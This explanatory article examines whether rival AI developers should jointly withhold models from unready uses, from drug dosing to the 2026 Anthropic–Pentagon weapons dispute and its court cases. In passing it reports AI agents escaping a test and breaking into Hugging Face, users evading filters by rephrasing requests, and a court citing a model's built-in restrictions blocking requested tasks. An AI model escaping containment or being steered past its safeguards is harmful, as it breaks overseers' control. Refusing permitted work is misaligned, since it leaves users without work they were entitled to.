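# Joint Decisions by AI Developers to Withhold Products from Uses They Are Not Ready For

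## What it means to say an AI product is not ready for a use

AI developers, the companies that build AI models and supply them to others, normally each decide on their own which uses of their products to allow. In a joint declaration, several competing developers would state publicly that their systems are not ready for one particular use, such as selecting military targets without human approval. They might also promise to turn away customers who want that use until a stated condition is met. Some people think this would keep unreliable systems out of dangerous work. Others object to rivals deciding together what customers may buy, or would leave the decision to government-backed standards.

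An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. A developer sells a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks. A software firm wants to build it into a hospital product that sets and changes patients' drug doses overnight. The product would send each order to the ward without a doctor or pharmacist checking it.

### Why a developer can trust one use and doubt another

The same model could also draft the hospital's discharge letters and help its programmers fix the billing system. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces this range of uses to the way developers train such models. The developer hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to fill them in. To do that well on arbitrary text, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which is also useful for tasks the model was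 not trained to do. Customers then adapt the model with written instructions (prompting) or with further training on their own examples (fine-tuning).

A wide range of uses makes a model harder to test. A bank that builds a system only to predict loan defaults can hold back some old loans with known outcomes and count how often the system gets them right. The test has an obvious target and a bounded set of inputs, and another tester can reproduce it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test against, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and a particular job "quite tenuous". *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for searching public test sets, gives a small example. For a user who wanted a model to write programming functions, the relevant questions leaned towards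 Python, and the ranking of the models changed from one subset of questions to another. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) argues that a model provider's guarantees are general by nature, so they cannot give a customer confidence in one specific use.

AI performance can vary widely between medication tasks. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, OpenAI's o4-mini model agreed with expert pharmacists on 96 percent of medication-error classifications. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, found much worse results on dosing, a related task. Between July and September 2025, they tested six freely available chatbots on three hypothetical patients with acute kidney injury. Average agreement with the published literature was 63 percent, ranging from 28 percent for Google Gemini to 94 percent for OpenEvidence, a chatbot built for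 clinicians. Repeating a question often produced a different dose. Over three tries with ChatGPT, the highest daily dose exceeded the lowest by an average of 469 percent. These figures are not a score for today's products, because the chatbots tested are well behind current models, three hard cases make a small sample, and specialists themselves often give a range of doses. They do suggest that a good result on one medication task is poor evidence of how well a product will do on another.

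Performance can also vary within a single task. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* reports that language models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines newer than their training data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls such abilities "jagged". It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report finds that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. So a developer can be fairly confident about using a product for discharge letters, where a doctor reads the draft and most errors take a minute to fix, but have little reason to be confident about using it for overnight dosing.

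### Use case and readiness

A claim that a product is not ready has to name a use case, meaning a task in a setting, that is specific enough to test. "Medicine" is far too broad, and "drug dosing" is still too vague. "Adjusting antibiotic doses for adult inpatients with kidney injury, with no clinician checking the order" is specific enough.

Whether a person supervises the product matters as much as the rest of that description. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* summarises a crossover study by Ong and colleagues, in which a model and a physician together caught significantly more medication errors than either did alone. Evidence of that kind supports supervised use but shows very little about what happens without a physician.

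An AI system is ready for a use when there is evidence that it meets a stated standard of performance and oversight for that use. By this definition, a drug-dosing model might be accurate enough but still not ready, because nobody has shown that it meets the standard. It might also be ready for a hospital where a night pharmacist can stop an order, but not for one without a night pharmacist.

### "Not yet" and "never"

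Withholding means refusing to supply a product for a use case. The developer in the dosing case could withhold its model because it gets too many doses wrong, or because its managers believe that a person must always decide a patient's treatment, however accurate the model is. Better evidence could end the first objection, but the second is one of principle and would remain even if the model scored perfectly on tests. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) raised both kinds of objection on behalf of the developer Anthropic, saying that today's systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values.

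A "not yet" needs an exit criterion, a published condition for ending the withholding, such as a test result confirmed by an independent body. Without one, outsiders cannot tell a "not yet" from a "never", and the developer can extend the refusal indefinitely or drop it when offered a large enough contract. A "never" needs no exit criterion because no test result would resolve the objection, so it ends only if people change their minds. Many people hold both objections to the same use, and it helps if they say which one would remain after a good test result.

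Utah has exit criteria in operation. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relaxes particular state rules for supervised trials of AI products, including several that renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set staged conditions for one of them, run by the company Legion Health for psychiatric medicines:

- A physician reviews the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and must agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of them. That leaves room for four disagreements at most.
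- Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the event, and the bar rises to more than 99 percent, or nine disagreements at most.
- After that, physicians check a random sample each month.

The office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company may propose benchmarks but cannot set them alone, and that a company that misses one does not advance. The office has also revised a criterion that looked too loose. Doctronic, the first company to run one of the prescription-renewal trials, could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so prescriptions in one group no longer count toward another.

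The hypothetical dosing product would fall outside all of these renewal trials, because only a licensed physician may change a dose. This exclusion is also a "not yet," since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes that "nothing is excluded forever," though it requires more evidence as the risk rises.

### Who can withhold, and by what means

Several organisations stand between the developer and the patient, and each can refuse. A cloud host, which runs the model on its own computers and rents out access, can decline to serve the software firm. The software firm, called the deployer because it uses the developer's model in its own product, can build in a human check. The hospital can decline to buy. A regulator can forbid the use across its territory or withdraw permission it has given. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office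 of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the office to stop that trial at any time and for any reason.

The hospital's refusal protects only its own patients, while the developer's covers every customer of its model. Because only a few companies build the leading models, Wang and colleagues see those companies as having an outsized influence over what everyone else can build.

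A developer's least restrictive tool is its usage policy, the published rules that bind every customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any recommendation to start, stop or adjust a patient's medication, including the dose, before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. Such rules deter firms that intend to comply and give the developer grounds to cut off violators it detects, but they do not stop the model from answering. After OpenAI revised its wording on legal and medical advice in October 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would keep working as before and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability.

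A developer can also rewrite its own policy. Anthropic once applied its human-review rule only to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses, an exemption that might have allowed the dosing product. The current version, in force since 12 November 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, has no such general exemption. OpenAI loosened its policy in 2022, when it stopped making software firms wait for approval of their applications and began monitoring for violations instead.

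A contract term can fit the setting better than a general policy. For example, the developer might require a pharmacist's signature on every order and keep the right to inspect the records. But the term binds only the customer who signs it, and bargaining can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. Anthropic, for instance, reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers.

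Technical blocks, such as filters that stop certain outputs, work whatever the customer intends. But a filter acts on the text of a request, and a question about an antibiotic dose reads the same whether a pharmacist will check the answer or a machine will carry it out. A block strict enough to prevent unsupervised dosing would therefore prevent supervised dosing too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can also get round some blocks by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

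Limiting access to vetted users partly solves the first problem, because the developer can ask about the ward before lifting the block. Anthropic runs such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants exceptions, each for one partner, one use and one set of conditions, and requires platforms to get approval before passing on direct access to its models. Vetting takes staff time, and an applicant's practice can gradually change after approval.

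The bluntest restriction is to refuse to sell to a customer at all. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Refusing to sell to the hospital would prevent unsupervised dosing with that developer's model, but the hospital would also be unable to use the model for discharge letters.

None of these tools affects a developer that has not joined in the refusal, or a model that anyone can download. Once a developer has released a model for download, it cannot recall the model, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

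### Four forms of restraint

Restraint on a use case can take four forms, and they differ in who decides and in what keeps the decision in place.

| Form | In the dosing case | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral refusal | One developer bars unsupervised dosing. The software firm can ask its rivals. | That developer's own policy |
| Parallel refusals | Three developers each bar it, without any agreement among them. | Three separate policies, which each can change alone |
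| Joint declaration | The three publish one statement that their systems are not ready, with or without a promise to withhold. | Reputation, and the promise if they make one |
| Legal ban | A legislature or regulator forbids it. | Legal penalties, which also reach developers who disagree |

The Anthropic and OpenAI rules on medical decisions look like parallel refusals. The current versions took effect eight days apart in November 2026, and each company presents its rules as its own. If the companies had a private understanding, the policies would not reveal it, which is part of why this area is awkward for lawyers. Developers have also made shared promises that stop short of a joint declaration. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, for example, they promised to report domains of appropriate and inappropriate use.

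All four forms differ from a pause in development, in which companies stop or slow their work on more capable models. A developer that withholds its model from unsupervised dosing can still train the next model, sell the current one for other uses, and run dosing trials in which a pharmacist checks every order. Meeting an exit criterion more or less depends on trials like these, since somebody has to produce the evidence.

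### Where people part company

People who agree that a use needs evidence may still disagree about who should judge it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic trial. They objected that the state had started it without consulting them, and said medical professionals should review every such proposal beforehand. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practising clinicians had vetted the plan, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. A public office and a professional board thus disagreed even about a narrow trial with published benchmarks. Developers who declared a use unready would be judging their own products. They know the models better than anyone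 outside, but they would also have a financial stake in the answer.

A declaration also might not hold. If three developers turn the dosing firm away, its contract becomes more attractive to whichever of them gives in first. A developer that defects by supplying the firm may be hard to spot when the same model serves the same hospital for a dozen permitted tasks. A supplier outside the agreement can take the contract without breaking any promise.

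Competition authorities have long been suspicious of agreements among competitors to refuse a class of customer, because such agreements can keep prices up or shut out a newcomer. The dosing firm might well be that newcomer, and it could argue that three rivals had closed its market based on a standard they wrote themselves.

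## The 2026 dispute over AI in fully autonomous weapons

AI developers came closest to a joint declaration in the last week of February 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said their models should not run fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. By the weekend the government had banned Anthropic and signed a contract with OpenAI.

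### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the terms in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

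Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these exceptions. It delivered the model, and the Pentagon and its contractors ran it on systems where Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quoted one source who doubted that Anthropic could see enough of what the military did with Claude, and another who insisted that it could. Lin later found it undisputed that the company could not see this use directly.

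The exceptions did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude became the only model on the military's classified systems. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts, but their models ran only on unclassified systems.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "all lawful uses" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

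The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use AI in either of the ways Anthropic feared, and that its objection was to a private company having a say over military operations. *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. The article also quotes Jerry McGinn, an expert on military contracting, who said suppliers don't usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products, because the Pentagon would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract.

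For weapons, though, the law is less restrictive than Michael implied. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that Congress has regulated the use of force in general, but only Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, so a promise to use a model only for lawful purposes lets the customer set much of the limit on autonomous weapons.

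Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

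Anthropic refused on 26 February in a public statement, in which Amodei called today's systems too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He left open the possibility of using AI in them later, saying that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

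Amodei publicly defended the surveillance exception on principle, arguing that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. In private emails to Michael, he had also raised a practical worry that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Fixing that problem would not answer his public objection, and a more capable model would arguably strengthen that objection.

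Amodei did not specify what would change his "not yet" to fully autonomous weapons. He did not name an error rate, a test or a body that would judge the results. He said only that the weapons needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", so a suspicious official could take "not yet" to mean "never".

### Altman's memo and the employees' letters

On the evening of Amodei's statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, he wrote that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. He added a third red line, that people should stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He also wrote that OpenAI would seek its own deal to put its models on classified systems.

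Altman told CNBC the next morning that OpenAI had the same few red lines as Anthropic, and that other companies "also independently agree with" them. The companies took the same position separately, and none had promised another that it would turn the Pentagon down.

Their employees asked for more. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing both uses. That amounts to a request for a joint declaration with a promise to withhold. The count of signatures rose quickly:

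- The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google in an early report, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on 27 February.
- Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google.
- By 10 March Fortune (2026) had nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later gave the figure as nearly a thousand.

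In a separate letter, more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits on its Gemini models. The letters show that many of the people who build these systems wanted their companies to refuse together, but none of the signatories could commit their employers to doing so.

### OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal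 and baseless'* (2026) notes.

The company published parts of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Altman's three red lines and says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The two companies' terms differ in what they forbid and in how the developer can enforce them.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
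|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with listed laws; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
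| Other military uses | A usage policy, looser than the commercial one | "All lawful purposes" |
| Means of enforcement | Contract only; the customer runs the model out of Anthropic's sight | Contract, plus cloud-only access through safety filters that OpenAI runs, with OpenAI staff involved |

Anthropic's weapons exception applied regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI's applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what the Pentagon's own rules forbid. If the department dropped that requirement for some class of weapon, Anthropic's wording would still rule out using Claude, but OpenAI's, on a plain reading, would no longer rule out using ChatGPT. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published clause on human control does not include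 that limit, although the next sentence cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 2023.

OpenAI is better able to enforce its limits than Anthropic was. It never hands the model over, and it can update its filters and watch for violations, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract excludes. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre.

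The Intercept (2026) reported widespread criticism of the vague terms, and OpenAI and the Pentagon added the stricter surveillance wording on 2 March. They also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The new wording did not change the weapons clause.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone in an Anthropic statement and said the memo did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the supply-chain label, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI simply undercut a rival. But the deal gave the Pentagon another supplier for classified work on the day it was dropping its only existing one.

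### What xAI and Google accepted

Axios reported that xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard of "all lawful use" at any level of classification, though officials did not see its model, Grok, as a full replacement for Claude. xAI was also the only leading developer to bid in its own right in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI worked only on turning spoken commands into digital instructions in the contest and stayed out of drone control and target selection.

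OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary safeguards for unclassified systems. One of Axios's sources thought this hardly mattered, because people using those systems mostly wanted help making slides.

Google was still negotiating in February, and the Pentagon insisted that it would have to accept "all lawful purposes" too. By early May Google had a Pentagon deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that an employees' letter against military use of the company's technology had gathered around a thousand signatures. The Pentagon's earlier insistence makes it unlikely that Google won a flat exception like Anthropic's, but does not show what terms Google accepted. In 2018 a staff revolt led Google to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. One person told Fortune that employees now find it harder to organise because the company has since closed many internal mailing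 lists and its internal social network.

### The penalties

The Pentagon followed Hegseth's post with formal designations under two laws. One of them, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael wrote in a four-page supporting memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted an approval role in operations. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it for permission to make an exception to a red line.

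Agencies with no part in the dispute cut Anthropic off within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything. One business partner switched to another developer's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

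The Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the Section 3252 designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In the first case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was protected speech and a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly.

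She did not think it had done so. The exceptions had been in place for two years without complaint, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument reached the press. Government lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms, which implied that signing would not have removed the risk.

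Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before punishing it, and that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition. She struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier.

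In the second case, however, a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users had requested. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

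Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. According to the law firm Jones Walker, one rests on Section 3252, a Pentagon statute, and Anthropic could challenge it in an ordinary district court. The other rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers procurement across the federal government. Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that companies challenge exclusions under that act directly in the D.C. Circuit. Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from the order that defence contractors have no dealings with it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still keeps Claude out of the military's systems and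 its contractors' work on them.

The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin saw its action as punishment for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw it as a customer's reaction to a refused contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that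 had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the line left out

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban, while the Pentagon was still phasing Claude out. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

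This use probably fell outside Anthropic's exception. Amodei had defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He had also listed operational planning among the military uses that Anthropic supported. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in the war and said that humans made the final decisions. If humans did make those decisions, neither Anthropic's exception nor OpenAI's clause would have ruled out this use of Maven.

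Neither company had said publicly whether its model was ready to help choose targets at that speed. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers work at once and planners may have chosen some targets well beforehand. But at that pace, whether a model is ready depends partly on whether the people approving targets have time to review them properly.

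One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Claude's role, if any, is also unknown. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role Claude had in the strike. His answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model. If the press reports are right, the failure happened with people in the loop, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented it.

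### Shared words and separate contracts

Anthropic and OpenAI described their red lines in almost the same words, but they never agreed on a shared contract clause. Each negotiated the meaning of "autonomous weapons" separately with the Pentagon, and as a result one contract excluded them outright while the other restated existing rules. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard without exceptions. A shared clause would have made the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI harder to exploit, although it could not have bound xAI.

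The Pentagon was also an unusually powerful customer. On the same day, it offered OpenAI classified work and threatened Anthropic's business with other companies. Anthropic's court victory limits only such threats. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still lawfully drop a developer that refuses a use and buy from a rival that accepts it.

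## The case for a joint declaration by AI developers

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic in February because OpenAI was willing to sell to it. Supporters of joint restraint conclude that developers who share a doubt about a use should refuse it together. They argue that developers learn how their systems fail before customers do, but that a developer who refuses alone on the basis of that knowledge mostly loses the sale to a competitor. If the leading developers all refuse, the customer has no comparable supplier. The refusal also covers only one use for a limited time, so developers give up far less than they would in a general pause in AI development.

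### What developers know first

A developer tests its model before any customer has it and later hears about failures from many customers, while a single customer, such as a hospital, sees only its own. Developers also learn of faults that their products share. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if the breach had been its own. If a weakness is that common, a warning from one company about one product understates how widespread it is.

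The same breach shows that developers are not always the first to learn of a failure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. A ward pharmacist would notice a wrong dose before the model's developer did. Developers probably know most about how a model fails in general, but a declaration about one use should also draw on the records of people who use the model for that purpose.

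### Why refuse together

*Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published by Just Security before Anthropic's deadline expired, argued for a joint refusal. It urged Google and OpenAI not to undercut Anthropic, while acknowledging that defence contracts are tempting because they are large and stable and bring political goodwill. Only a few developers make frontier models, the most capable ones available, and the essay argued that this "scarcity creates leverage, but only if it is exercised collectively." If rivals took the business instead, it warned, the Pentagon and every other powerful customer would learn that pressure works.

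Just Security also argued that a company that undercut Anthropic would hurt itself. Its safety commitments would look like slogans, and it might share the blame for later harm, as Facebook did over ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. It would also have no practical way to check whether the military was keeping to "lawful purposes" once its model was inside classified systems. If a developer cannot see what happens after the sale, its best chance to prevent a use is before it signs. This last point is weaker for a cloud-only arrangement like OpenAI's.

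OpenAI's deal soon confirmed the worry about rivals. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded more generally that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another will probably step in.

A joint refusal in February would not have included xAI, which had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. It might still have worked for a time, because officials did not regard xAI's Grok as a full replacement for Claude. If OpenAI and Google had also refused, the Pentagon would have had to use a model it thought weaker or negotiate.

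It would also have had more reason to accept Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability. A customer that can buy elsewhere gains little from a long programme of trials with a reluctant supplier, but if every good supplier sets the same condition, the trials become the quickest way to get the product.

A joint declaration would have to fix the terms of the refusal as well as announce that the companies agree. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" blamed the problem on a lack of information. It said the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic's Pentagon stand in open letter* quotes its next line: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." That explanation was only partly right, because Altman publicly announced that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI still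 agreed to a looser weapons clause later that day.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" statement supports

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement concerned the development of AI rather than its uses, and they did not ask any company to slow down yet or to withhold any product.

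According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman's claim that OpenAI helped shape it. People who build these systems, and several who run the companies, therefore accept the premise that restraint has to be collective.

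It is harder to judge how widely their colleagues accept it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a tally from the first evening that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that tally, 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic had signed, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign than the average employee. The total number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

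The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Schulman's position is the closest to the case for a joint declaration, but in the statement itself the signatories ask Washington for help.

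Employees' actions in the weapons dispute are better evidence about uses in particular. Besides the letter, staff from rival companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Fortune reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

Some lawmakers also want developers to negotiate with one another. On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the framework should not replace legislation. The same reasoning applies to a declaration about a single use of AI, which could cover the months or years before a regulator has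 a standard ready.

### The cost of refusing one use

A general pause would be very expensive. In July, Axios attributed roughly 40 percent of the US stock market to expectations about AI, and noted the fear that an American slowdown would give China the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, even Amodei (2026), who wants to slow development, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits.

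A developer that withholds its model from unsupervised drug dosing gives up comparatively little, since the rest of its business continues. The software firm loses, and so do patients in hospitals with no night pharmacist if the product would have been safe. The possible loss to patients is a good reason to make the refusal temporary and to keep trials going.

Narrow agreements may also be easier to reach. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked several possible agreements between governments by feasibility. He put a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses", such as making biological weapons, first and limits on how fast AI can improve itself last. This ranking offers some support, but a ban on making biological weapons would be permanent, since nobody expects better test scores to make them acceptable. Companies might find it harder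 to agree on a temporary restriction, which they would have to keep under review.

The claim that a narrow refusal does little harm is less convincing for weapons than for medicine. If an adversary fielded reliable autonomous weapons first, even a short delay could do serious harm.

### A design for stopping together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) gives the most detailed design for a joint stop, though it is also about stopping development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) sets out the five steps of that design, which the table adapts to unsupervised antibiotic dosing for inpatients with kidney injury.

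| Step | Coordinated pausing | Adapted to unsupervised dosing |
|---|---|---|
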